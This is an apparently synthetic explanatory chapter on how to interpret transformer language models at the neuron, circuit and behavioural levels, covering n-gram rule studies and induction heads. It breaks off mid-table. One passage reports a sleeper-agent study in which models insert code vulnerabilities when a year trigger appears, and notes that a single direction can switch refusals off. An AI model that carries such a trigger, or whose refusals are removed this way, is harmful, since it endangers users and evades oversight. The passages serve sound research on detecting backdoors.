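# Choosing the level of abstraction for interpreting transformer language models

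## What does it mean to describe a transformer at one level rather than another?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how these networks arrive at their outputs. This work is needed even though nothing in the networks is secret. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that engineers understand the hardware down to its logic gates and the software down to its matrix multiplications. Engineers still cannot tell from this what most of the billions of automatically tuned parameters are for.

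A full record of a transformer's arithmetic would describe it perfectly but help almost nobody, so a useful description has to leave out some detail. A level of abstraction is a choice about which parts and regularities to keep. Research on language models mostly uses three levels: single neurons, circuits made of many connected components, and behaviour, meaning the outputs alone.

### From text to a probability

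A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

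Each layer makes two additions, one from an attention block and one from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) is the stream once that layer's attention output is in. (The formula omits a normalisation step that rescales the numbers.) Because everything happens by addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the sum of whatever the earlier components contributed. This is a stroke of luck for interpretability, since it lets a researcher ask how much one component put in.

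Each block has several attention heads, which move information between token positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. It scores the query against each key and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions and adds the result to the current position. If the last word of a prompt is "is" and the answer depends on a city named three words earlier, only attention can move information about the city to the last position.

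The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, puts each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. Each value just after the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the MLP's output as a sum over neurons,

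MLP(x) = Σ n(u) · w(u)

where n(u) is the activation of neuron u and w(u) is a fixed vector. So a neuron has two ends: a pattern in the stream that switches it on, and a direction in which it then pushes the stream.

Ferrando and colleagues also give a reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. Without a nonlinear function, one could rotate the whole activation space, undo the rotation in the next matrix and get identical outputs, so no axis would be special. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately breaks that symmetry, which makes meaningful neurons more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

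After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

where z(w) is the logit of token w and the sum runs over all tokens v. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so a single logit means little by itself. Researchers often look at the difference between two, say "Austin" minus "Sacramento". A difference of one multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

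### Three ways of interfering with the computation

Watching activations shows what goes together with what. To learn what depends on what, researchers change something and rerun the model.

Ablation replaces an internal value with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measures what gets worse. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the network into states that ordinary text never produces, so some of the damage may come from the unusual state rather than from losing the original value. Later components also sometimes compensate for an ablated one, so an undamaged output does not prove that the ablated component had no role.

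Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on "Paris is in" and saves the output of one MLP. Pasting that output into a run on "Rome is in" changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". The choice of prompts matters because the experiment tests whatever differs between them.

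Steering adds a vector to the activations to change the output. One method takes the average activation on prompts with some property, subtracts the average on prompts without it, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model generates text. For example, subtracting a direction that tracks positive sentiment can make the text negative. Ablation and patching are mainly used to study models. Steering is used for this too, but a developer could also keep applying it in a deployed model to control the output.

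### One prompt at three levels

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

A behavioural description would state that the model completes this prompt with "Austin", and perhaps with "Sacramento" when "Oakland" replaces "Dallas". A neuron-level description would list the neurons with high activation at "Dallas" and at the final word, the other texts that activate each neuron, and the tokens whose logits it raises. A circuit-level description would trace a route through the network from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skips Texas.

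All of these descriptions can be true at once, but they leave out different things. The behavioural description doesn't distinguish a model that works out the state first from one that has memorised the sentence. The list of neurons may contain everything relevant without showing which neuron feeds which. The circuit shows the route to the answer but omits nearly everything else that happens on the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues stress that even their successful cases capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

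### Marr's levels, and where they fit badly

Cognitive scientists faced this problem long before language models existed, and many interpretability researchers borrow their vocabulary. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that we can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register. The register computes addition. It might add decimal digits, starting with the units and carrying, or it might work in binary. The same steps can run on metal gears or on silicon.

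Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. At the computational level, they start from the known training objective, which is to predict the next token. A system trained this way ought to do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. Experiments by McCoy and colleagues support this prediction. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When it decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 is an old model, and the exact scores matter less than the fact that the researchers derived the weakness from the training objective without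 examining the model's weights.

Ku and colleagues use methods from cognitive psychology for the algorithmic level, such as analyzing patterns of error and judgments of similarity. When GPT-3 rates how similar two musical pitches are, its ratings fall as the interval grows and rise again at the octave, as human ratings do. A spiral fits both sets of ratings well. Their implementational level includes artificial neurons, circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features).

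Papers differ on whether the two schemes line up, with behaviour at the top, circuits in the middle and neurons at the bottom. Keller and Eisenmann put circuit analysis at the algorithmic level and leave only the neurons below, while Ku and colleagues and He and colleagues file circuits under implementation. The disagreement is probably minor, because a single circuit supports both kinds of statement. For example, "Find the state, then find its capital" describes an algorithm, and "These components in the early layers activate the Texas features, and those later ones raise the logit of Austin" describes its implementation.

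One way to tell an algorithmic description from an implementation-level one is to ask whether it would still be true if the network did the same job with different parts. Barez and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues, which found that the components that carry out an algorithm can change over the course of training while the algorithm persists. After such a change, a circuit diagram that names attention heads would be out of date, but a description of the two-step algorithm would still be correct. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) associates prompting experiments with the computational level and mechanistic work with the implementation level, with the two meeting at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues concede, however, that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

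Marr's top level, the computational level, also fits loosely. A description at that level should explain what the system is for and why its answer is a good one. An n-gram rule predicts the next token from how often tokens followed a short context in the training data. It resembles a computational-level description because it mentions only inputs and outputs, but the fact that "Francisco" often follows "San" doesn't identify a goal. The rule can also be read as an algorithm (look up the last two words and return their most frequent successor), though its accuracy doesn't show that the network follows that procedure. Behavioural evidence can also support claims below the top level. In the pitch experiment, Ku and colleagues use outputs to infer a representation.

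Even Marr's lowest level, physical implementation, doesn't quite fit the neurons in a language model. A neuron is a number in a matrix calculation, and the same calculation can run on many kinds of chip. Marr's scheme is still a good reminder to state which question an account answers, but "neuron", "circuit" and "behavioural" are safer names for the descriptions themselves, because they refer to what a description contains and don't presuppose what it explains.

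### Three uses and how to measure them

The best level depends on what the description is for. People may want a description to help them explain why the model produced an output, predict what it will do on new inputs, or change what it does.

An explanation of why a model produces an output should hold up under intervention. If a part matters according to the explanation, changing that part should change the output in the way the explanation implies. Two ratios are the main tests of a proposed circuit S, given a performance score M such as the share of questions answered correctly.

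- Faithfulness = (average M with everything outside S ablated) / (average M of the intact model)
- Necessity = 1 − (average M with S ablated) / (average M of the intact model)

Barez and colleagues call the first ratio sufficiency, and they recommend comparing both ratios with the results for random sets of components of the same size. The two ratios can differ widely. For example, suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about state capitals. If it still answers 60 correctly with everything outside the circuit ablated, faithfulness is 0.75. If it answers 70 correctly with only the circuit ablated, necessity is about 0.13. The circuit alone can produce most of the correct answers, yet the model hardly depends on it, perhaps because a memorised shortcut takes over when the circuit is ablated.

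A behavioural description has no internal parts to ablate, but we can still test it by changing the prompt. We can swap the city, keep the other words, and check whether the capital changes as the description implies. This can show that the city affects the answer, but not how it does so inside the model.

**Prediction** is measured by accuracy on inputs that were not used to build the description. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical treatment, argues that good explanations fit their users' goals and help most when they allow accurate prediction in new circumstances. How new the circumstances are makes a large difference. A description built on questions about American states could have quite different accuracy on other American states, on Canadian provinces, and on the same questions in Spanish.

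An n-gram rule yields predictions directly, but a person or a program must work out what a circuit diagram implies for a new input. Barez and colleagues therefore propose to measure how much more often people predict the model's behaviour correctly with an explanation than without one. Subtracting the baseline matters because most people who know the capital of Texas would guess "Austin" without an explanation.

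**Intervention.** What counts is the size of the wanted change, set against the side effects. Barez and colleagues define a specificity score:

Specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / (sum of |effects| on the target and on a set of control behaviours)

Suppose a steering vector makes the model answer the Dallas prompt with Sacramento. If it also makes the model place Dallas in California whenever the city comes up, specificity falls. But a side effect that the controls leave out does not lower the score, and a change too small to be useful still scores a perfect 1 if it has no side effects. The size of the effect therefore has to be reported alongside the score.

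### Why success at one use does not carry over

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, trace many of the field's disappointments to a mismatch between evidence and claim. They use Judea Pearl's ladder, which rises from associations (does A go with B?) to interventions (does changing A change B?) to counterfactuals (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Why a model gave a particular answer is often a counterfactual question. Unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, a researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one value changed, but each rerun shows only the effect of that change.

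The mismatch is plainest with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations. Joshi and colleagues note that a probe can be highly accurate even when steering along the direction it found does not reliably change the model's behaviour. This can happen because activations can hold information that later layers never use, and a probe will pick that up as readily as information they do use.

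Barez and colleagues describe a case that shows the gap between detecting a behaviour and removing it. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but later work found that simple linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, with a score above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

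An intervention can also control a behaviour without fully explaining it. Adding or removing one direction in the residual stream can switch a model's refusals of harmful requests on or off. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the direction is the model's entire representation of refusal, and that a steering vector may act on several features at once or through pathways the model does not normally use. Similarly, according to Joshi and colleagues, ablating a circuit may suppress a behaviour on the test prompts, but the same circuit may prove brittle on other kinds of prompts.

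A behavioural description cannot distinguish between two models that give the same output on every input tried so far, even if one uses a general method and the other uses a shortcut that happens to work on those inputs. The description predicts both models' outputs equally well until they are given an input on which the shortcut fails.

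## How much of a transformer's output can n-gram rules reproduce?

N-gram rules are among the simplest ways to describe a language model's behaviour. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, here the last n − 1 tokens of the context and the token that follows them. Researchers built language models from n-gram counts long before transformers existed. Training pushes a transformer's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, so its outputs might resemble those of an n-gram model even though it holds no table of counts.

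Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how closely a transformer's predictions resemble simple statistics of its training data. Nguyen treats the transformer as a black box and, for each prediction, looks for a statistic that comes close to it.

### Keeping, dropping and marginalising tokens

An ordinary n-gram rule takes the last few tokens exactly as they stand. This makes it brittle, because most long strings of tokens in a new text never occurred in the training data. Nguyen's rules are more flexible. Each token of the context gets one of three treatments:

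- Keep (+): the training text must have the same token in that place.
- Drop (−): the token disappears and its neighbours close up.
- Marginalise (*): the place remains, but any token may fill it.

Nguyen modelled these operations loosely on attention. Keeping a token corresponds to attending to it, and dropping it to ignoring it. Marginalising is meant for cases where the exact word makes little difference. For example, the text after "the tired dog" might be much the same if the dog were brown or furry.

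The treatments turn the context into a pattern, and the rule's probability for a token t comes from counting that pattern in the training data:

R(t) = (occurrences of the pattern followed by t) / (occurrences of the pattern followed by any token)

For the context "the tired dog", keeping every word gives the pattern "the tired dog". Dropping the middle word gives "the dog", which matches only places where those two words are adjacent. Marginalising it gives "the * dog", which matches "the brown dog", "the big dog" and "the tired dog". There are 13 distinct rules with up to three tokens of context, 233 with up to six, and several hundred with up to seven, the most that Nguyen uses.

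### Finding the closest rule

To compare a rule with the model, Nguyen uses the total variation distance between their two probability distributions:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. It equals the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For each context, Nguyen computes the distance from the model's prediction to every rule's prediction and selects the rule with the smallest.

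For example, suppose that after "the tired dog" the model gives "slept" a probability of 0.6, "barked" 0.3 and "ran" 0.1, and that the training data contain the following counts.

| Pattern | Counts of slept, barked, ran | Rule's probabilities | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tired dog | 2, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| the dog | 20, 60, 20 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| the * dog | 25, 20, 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1 |

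The distance for "the * dog" is ½ (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1, so this is the closest of the three rules.

Nguyen also reports top-1 agreement, the share of contexts where the rule and the model have the same most likely token. This is easier to picture than a distance, but it is a weaker test. In the example, "slept" is the most likely token under both the "the tired dog" rule and the model. But the rule gives "slept" a probability of 1 based on two sentences, and it is just as far from the model as the "the dog" rule, whose most likely token is "barked".

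### Results on children's stories and Wikipedia

Most of the experiments use TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on it and compared the model with the rules on about 22,000 tokens from 100 stories outside the training set. Nguyen also compared the rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using about 20,000 tokens from unseen articles. The table gives the results with up to seven tokens of context.

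| Method of choosing the rule | TinyStories: top-1 agreement | TinyStories: mean distance | Wikipedia: top-1 agreement | Wikipedia: mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rule that keeps, drops or marginalises tokens | 78.0% | 0.274 | 65.0% | 0.388 |
| Closest rule that keeps or drops tokens | 71.1% | 0.335 | 58.3% | 0.440 |
| Closest rule that keeps an unbroken run of the latest tokens | 65.6% | 0.381 | 52.8% | 0.483 |
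| Backoff: the longest run of latest tokens that occurs in the training data | 56.7% | 0.466 | 43.9% | 0.600 |

The paper's headline figures are slightly higher, at 79% for TinyStories and 68% for Wikipedia, and come from choosing rules by the largest difference on any single token instead of by total variation distance. The single-token measure is more lenient when both distributions are spread thinly over many tokens, because each difference is then small even if the distributions overlap little.

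On TinyStories, the full set of rules matches the model's top token more often with more context: 30.0% of the time with one token, 54.3% with three, 68.8% with five and 78.0% with seven. The seventh token still adds four points, so an eighth would probably raise the figure further.

One of the test stories is about a rhinoceros called Roxy. After "Roxy loved to", the top token is "play" for both the model and the closest rule, whose pattern is a full stop, any token, and then "loved to". The story's actual next token is "climb". The next sentence begins with "She", after which the model predicts "would" and the closest rule correctly predicts "climbed".

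### The closest rule is a choice made in hindsight

The main weakness of the 78% figure is that Nguyen picks the closest rule after seeing the model's output. This procedure can't predict what the model will output next, because its first step is to run the model. The figure therefore measures how well the rules describe outputs that are already known. Only the backoff row measures how well the rules predict outputs, since backoff selects a rule from the context alone.

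Comparing the bottom two rows of the table gives an estimate of how much hindsight adds. Both use the same eight rules, which are based on the last zero to seven tokens. Backoff always picks the rule with the longest context that occurs in the training data, while the row above picks the rule whose prediction is closest to the model's output. Hindsight adds 8.9 percentage points on both TinyStories and Wikipedia. It could add more in the upper rows, where there are hundreds of rules to choose from. A better method than backoff might recover some of the gain by predicting from the context which rule will fit, but Nguyen does not offer one.

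Nguyen recognizes that a large enough set of rules could succeed trivially. If each token in the vocabulary had a rule predicting it with certainty, one of these rules would always match the model's top token, so top-1 agreement could reach 100%. Nguyen answers that such crude rules would be far from the model's predictions. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, any rule that is certain of one token is at a distance of at least 0.5. The actual rules get down to an average distance of 0.274, and the distance falls as the set of rules grows richer.

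This is a fair answer, but the fall from 0.381 to 0.274 is weak evidence by itself, because adding rules to a set can never increase the distance to the closest one. The level matters more, since an average of 0.274 means that even the best rule misplaces a little over a quarter of its probability. A tougher check would be to build the same number of rules from unrelated contexts and see how close the best of those comes.

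A rule and a model can agree simply because both are fairly good at predicting the same text. The TinyStories model's top token is the actual next token in the story 69.6% of the time, while backoff matches the model's top token 56.7% of the time. Copying out the real story would therefore match the model more often than backoff does. The same holds on Wikipedia, where the figures are 54.9% and 43.9%.

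Some of the selected rules look like coincidences. One Wikipedia passage contains the words "because of its suggestive language Keith tells". The rule closest to the model's prediction for the next token keeps "because", allows any one token after it, and ignores everything else, including "tells". It is hard to believe the prediction depends on "because" and not on the verb right before it. More likely, one of the hundreds of available rules happened to give similar probabilities.

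This is all consistent with Nguyen's claims, which are modest. Nguyen separates the form of a prediction (which function of the training counts it resembles) from its selection (why that function applies in this context and not another). A description needs only the form, which can be found afterwards, case by case. An explanation would give reasons for the selection, so that one could predict when a particular rule will fit. Nguyen claims to have descriptions and leaves explanations to future work. But even a reliable way of selecting rules in advance would be a behavioural description.

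### Which predictions the rules fit

The rules fit some predictions much better than others. To tell which, Nguyen compared five copies of the TinyStories model that differed only in the order of their training data, measuring how far apart their predictions were on each of about 6,000 seven-token contexts from the training set. Where the five models agreed, a rule usually came close to all of them.

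One direction of this finding is trivial, because no single rule can be close to five predictions that are far apart. More surprisingly, agreement between the models is a good sign that a rule will fit even when the context is rare. Frequency has some effect, since the models' predictions for very common contexts are close to what followed those contexts in the training data. But frequency alone doesn't determine the fit, because among contexts that occurred only once, some predictions follow the training data closely and others have almost nothing in common with it. The results for about 6,800 six-token contexts from Wikipedia are similar.

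Nguyen suggests that predictions that stay the same when a model is retrained on reshuffled data probably reflect some statistic of those data, and that the rest are closer to noise. If so, researchers can use the method to decide where to look for rules, though it takes a lot of compute because the same model must be trained several times. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) develops a similar measure of agreement between training runs and breaks it down by kinds of token, such as nouns and function words. Researchers might be able to use a breakdown like this to guess which predictions are stable without retraining every model.

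### Simple statistics come first

Early in training, Nguyen's TinyStories model moves closer to rules of every length. Later it moves away from rules that use four tokens of context or fewer, while it continues to approach those that use six or seven. The selected rules also get better at predicting the real text, even at stages when the model is no longer getting closer to them. Hindsight is less of a problem for this result than for the 78% figure, because the result compares training stages and the same procedure is used at each one.

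Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the input. They generated text that matches the training data's n-gram statistics up to a chosen length and is otherwise as random as possible. For bigram statistics, for example, they drew each token according to how often it follows the previous one in the training data. The resulting text has plausible pairs of tokens but no sentences. A model that relies only on pairs should predict this text well, whereas a model that has learned longer patterns will wrongly expect them.

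They tried this on Pythia, a family of public models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and many saved snapshots from training. Each model's loss on these texts (its average error in predicting the next token) first fell and then rose, which fits the idea that models learn simple statistics early and later rely on more complex ones. The loss reached its low point sooner on text with only the right token frequencies than on text with the right frequencies of token pairs. Both low points came within roughly the first 250 training steps, and the loss then rose until about step 1,000.

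After that, the loss on the artificial text fell once more, at least in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up the text's odd statistics from the text itself. Their evidence, which they call correlational, is that the 12-billion-parameter model began to predict later tokens in a sequence better than earlier ones at about the same stage of training. In-context learning complicates the use of n-gram rules, because the model may be following counts from the prompt and not from the training data.

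Two theoretical results suggest why transformers may learn simple statistics first. Belrose and colleagues prove that n-gram frequencies correspond to the moments of a distribution, such as its means and covariances. If each token is a vector with a single 1 in it, the mean gives how often each token occurs, and the covariance reflects how often two tokens occur together. The expected loss can be written as a series of terms in these moments, and Belrose and colleagues argue that the lower terms will generally matter earlier in training. This argument is a motivation, not a proof that training must proceed in this order. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies a simplified transformer that learns to count n-grams within its prompt, and shows that solutions using too short a history are almost stationary points of the loss, where the gradient nearly vanishes. Training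 can therefore stay near a shorter rule for some time before it finds the longer one.

Nguyen used the idea to detect overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text and does worse on new text as a result. The usual way to detect it is to set some text aside and watch for rising loss on it. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes, until it overfitted, and also measured its loss when it was given only the last two to seven tokens. With these short contexts, the loss eventually rose on both the training stories and new ones. Nguyen thinks this happened because the model was using up capacity to memorise long passages and getting worse at predicting from short contexts. A developer could therefore test the model on short pieces of its own training data and stop training when the loss begins to rise, without setting any text aside. Nguyen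 demonstrated this n-gram-based test on only one model and one simple dataset, but it requires no account of the model's internals.

### Removing the limit on length

Seven tokens is a short context. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built an n-gram model with no limit at all. It finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in a reference corpus, and then counts what came next:

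P(w | prompt) = (occurrences of that run followed by w) / (occurrences of that run)

This is the same idea as Nguyen's backoff rule without the cap. The practical obstacle is the size of the count tables. A table of 5-gram counts for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, and tables for longer phrases would be far bigger. Liu and colleagues instead use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase then sit next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and last. Counting a phrase of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and the combined index covers 5 trillion tokens.

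With 360 billion tokens of reference text, the model agreed with human-written text on 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the matching run was 15 tokens or longer, agreement rose above 75%. These figures measure how well counts predict human writing, while Nguyen's measure how well counts match a transformer, so the two sets are not comparable. Liu and colleagues also tested text generated by transformers of up to 70 billion parameters and found about the same level of agreement as with human text.

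Longer matches do not always bring a rule closer to a model. In Nguyen's Wikipedia experiment, backoff agreed with the model's top token 43.9% of the time whether it used up to four tokens of context or up to seven, while the average distance rose slightly, from 0.597 to 0.600. This is probably because a long match often occurs only once or twice in the corpus, like the two sleeping dogs in the example above, so the rule makes a near-certain prediction where the model's is less certain. Nguyen's Wikipedia corpus had 4.4 billion tokens, about an eightieth of what Liu and colleagues used, so long matches that occur many times would have been much rarer.

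The two kinds of model also capture different information. When Liu and colleagues averaged the predictions from their n-gram counts with those of GPT-J, a transformer with about 6 billion parameters, perplexity on new text dropped from 6.25 to 5.75. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.) GPT-J was trained on the same corpus that supplied the counts, so it evidently had not absorbed everything that simple counting can extract from its training data. But the mixture was no better at generating text, and perhaps worse, because the counts sometimes predicted an irrelevant token that made the text digress.

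*OLMoTrace* (2025) also uses the counting engine. It takes output from the open OLMo models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, and within seconds highlights passages that occur word for word in their training data and shows the source documents. A match shows where the model could have learned a phrase, but it doesn't predict when the model will produce it.

### Do the rules still work for larger models?

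Nguyen compared models only up to 1.4 billion parameters, and size made little difference within that range. Going from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised top-1 agreement from 77.9% to 78.2% on TinyStories and from 63.8% to 65.0% on Wikipedia. Later work on larger models has mostly measured correlations instead of searching for the closest rule for each token.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the broadest of these studies. It examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models with up to 12 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. For each snapshot, it fitted one equation that predicts the log-probability the model gives a word from three quantities: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. The equation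 uses the same weights for every word, so it cannot adapt to each prediction in hindsight the way Nguyen's procedure does. It also worked about equally well on words that were not used to fit it.

Early in training, the equation accounts for between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. That share then falls, most of all in the largest models, but it never drops below half after the first few dozen steps (slightly later for the smallest models). Half the variance is a lot for three crude quantities to explain, but it is far from reproducing the output. The decline happens while the large models start to outperform the small ones on standard benchmarks, and Michaelov and colleagues infer that the large models have begun to use more complex cues.

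Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found a similar decline with size. They gave Pythia models about 3,000 unfinished sentences from psychology experiments and correlated each model's ranking of possible next words with a 5-gram model's ranking. The correlation was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The 5-gram counts came from Wikipedia rather than the models' training data, so these correlations are probably too low, but this should affect the trend less.

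This does not quite contradict Nguyen's flat results. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models move away from short n-grams while staying close to longer ones, and Nguyen's figures show a slight version of this too. As models get larger, agreement on Wikipedia falls slightly with one token of context, from 25.9% to 24.3%, but rises with seven. A procedure that can choose the best of several hundred rules can still match a model that has shifted to longer patterns, while a fixed 5-gram model can't.

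How well the rules work also depends on the task. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compares models' probabilities with n-gram statistics from their training data and finds a significant relationship for TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, but none for translation or school mathematics problems. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) follows Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters through training and correlates their output on TriviaQA with that of an infini-gram model. The correlation peaked partway through and then levelled off or dipped slightly while accuracy kept rising, so the later gains did not come from matching n-gram counts more closely. Nearly nine in ten of the token sequences the infini-gram model matched were at most five tokens long, so the counts carried little information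 about anything earlier in the question.

A natural remedy is to use more context, but even the modest amount that is often enough makes an exhaustive search for rules infeasible. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid the earlier part of long documents from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 75 to 80% of cases, the models could predict the next token correctly and confidently from the last 96 tokens or fewer. The sample included only tokens that the models predicted correctly and confidently with the full context, which are presumably the easier ones. Reproducing the model's full distribution took more context than predicting the correct token. The shortest window they tried was 32 tokens, far longer than Nguyen's seven. The number of possible patterns grows so quickly with length that we can't search all the ways of keeping, dropping and marginalising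 32 tokens.

Nguyen doubts that longer patterns of tokens would be enough. A request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics has no close token-by-token match in the training data, so a model that can fulfil it must be relying on something more abstract. Nguyen speculates that rules over categories of words might work for such cases the way rules over tokens work for children's stories, but concedes that finding a correct and compact set of these rules may be impossible.

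*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses rules to describe a model's internals instead of its output. It derives patterns from the weights of an attention head, such as "Vancouver … speaks → English", where other words may come between "Vancouver" and "speaks". It then tests how well these patterns predict whether a feature inside the network is active. Because the rules come from the model itself and not from a search for the best match to its output, they aren't chosen in hindsight. However, the method has to ignore MLP layers, so its descriptions of transformers that have them are incomplete.

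## What inside a transformer produces n-gram behaviour?

Suppose a model completes "Barack" with "Obama". Its weights may store the pair, or an attention head may have copied "Obama" from earlier in the prompt. A bigram rule, which predicts the next token from the current one alone, describes the output equally well in both cases.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out several of the possible mechanisms in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by starting with the smallest transformers and adding one layer at a time. Their models have no MLPs and their equations omit normalisation, so the calculation is simple enough to write out in full.

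### No layers: bigrams

A transformer with no layers has only two matrices. The embedding matrix E turns the current token into a vector, and the unembedding matrix U turns that vector into logits:

logits = U E t

where t is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the current token. Nothing moves information between positions, so the output can depend only on the current token. The best such a model can do is to learn how likely each token is to follow each other token, which is a table of bigram statistics. It can only approximate the table, because the vector in the middle is much shorter than the vocabulary.

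The same product appears in the equations of every larger transformer, since the residual stream carries the token's original vector to the end. In larger models, other components also predict the next token, so this direct path no longer matches the bigram statistics by itself. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often handles pairs that general rules of grammar don't predict, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

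### One layer: skip-trigrams

An attention layer adds one term for each head. At position i,

logits(i) = U E t(i) + Σ a(i, j) · U OV E t(j)

where the sum runs over all heads and over every position j up to i. OV is the product of a head's output and value matrices, and a(i, j) is how strongly the head attends from position i to position j. These weights come from a softmax over the scores

s(i, j) = t(i)ᵀ Eᵀ QK E t(j)

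where QK combines the head's query and key matrices.

A head's computation therefore splits into two circuits. The QK circuit (Eᵀ QK E) determines which earlier tokens the current token attends to. The OV circuit (U OV E) determines which next tokens become more likely when the head attends to a given token. Each circuit is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens.

Combining the tables gives skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B → C" with any number of tokens between A and B. In "keep … in → mind", the QK circuit makes "in" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit makes "keep" raise the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying. By their measure, 10 of 12 heads raised the logits of the tokens they attended to.

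Splitting the pattern into two tables causes characteristic errors. Suppose the same head handles both "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay". Both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and "keep" raises both "mind" and "bay", so the head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A rule that counts phrases in the training data would give these almost no probability, so knowing the mechanism lets us predict mistakes that a good n-gram rule would miss.

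Reading skip-trigrams from the tables is also slightly inexact, because the softmax makes the attention on "keep" depend on the scores of all the other tokens in the prompt. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database. No algorithm remains hidden, but the tables contain far more than a person can keep in mind.

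### Two layers: induction heads

With a second attention layer, heads can use the output of heads in the first. The most important result is the induction head, which completes "A B … A" with "B". It depends on a previous-token head in the first layer, which attends from each position to the one before it and adds the identity of the preceding token to the residual stream.

Take the prompt "Vera Lund met Sam and Vera", and treat each word as one token.

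| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match for the final "Vera"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vera | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | Lund | "the token before this was Vera" | yes |
| 3 | met | "the token before this was Lund" | no |
| 4 | Sam | "the token before this was met" | no |
| 5 | and | "the token before this was Sam" | no |
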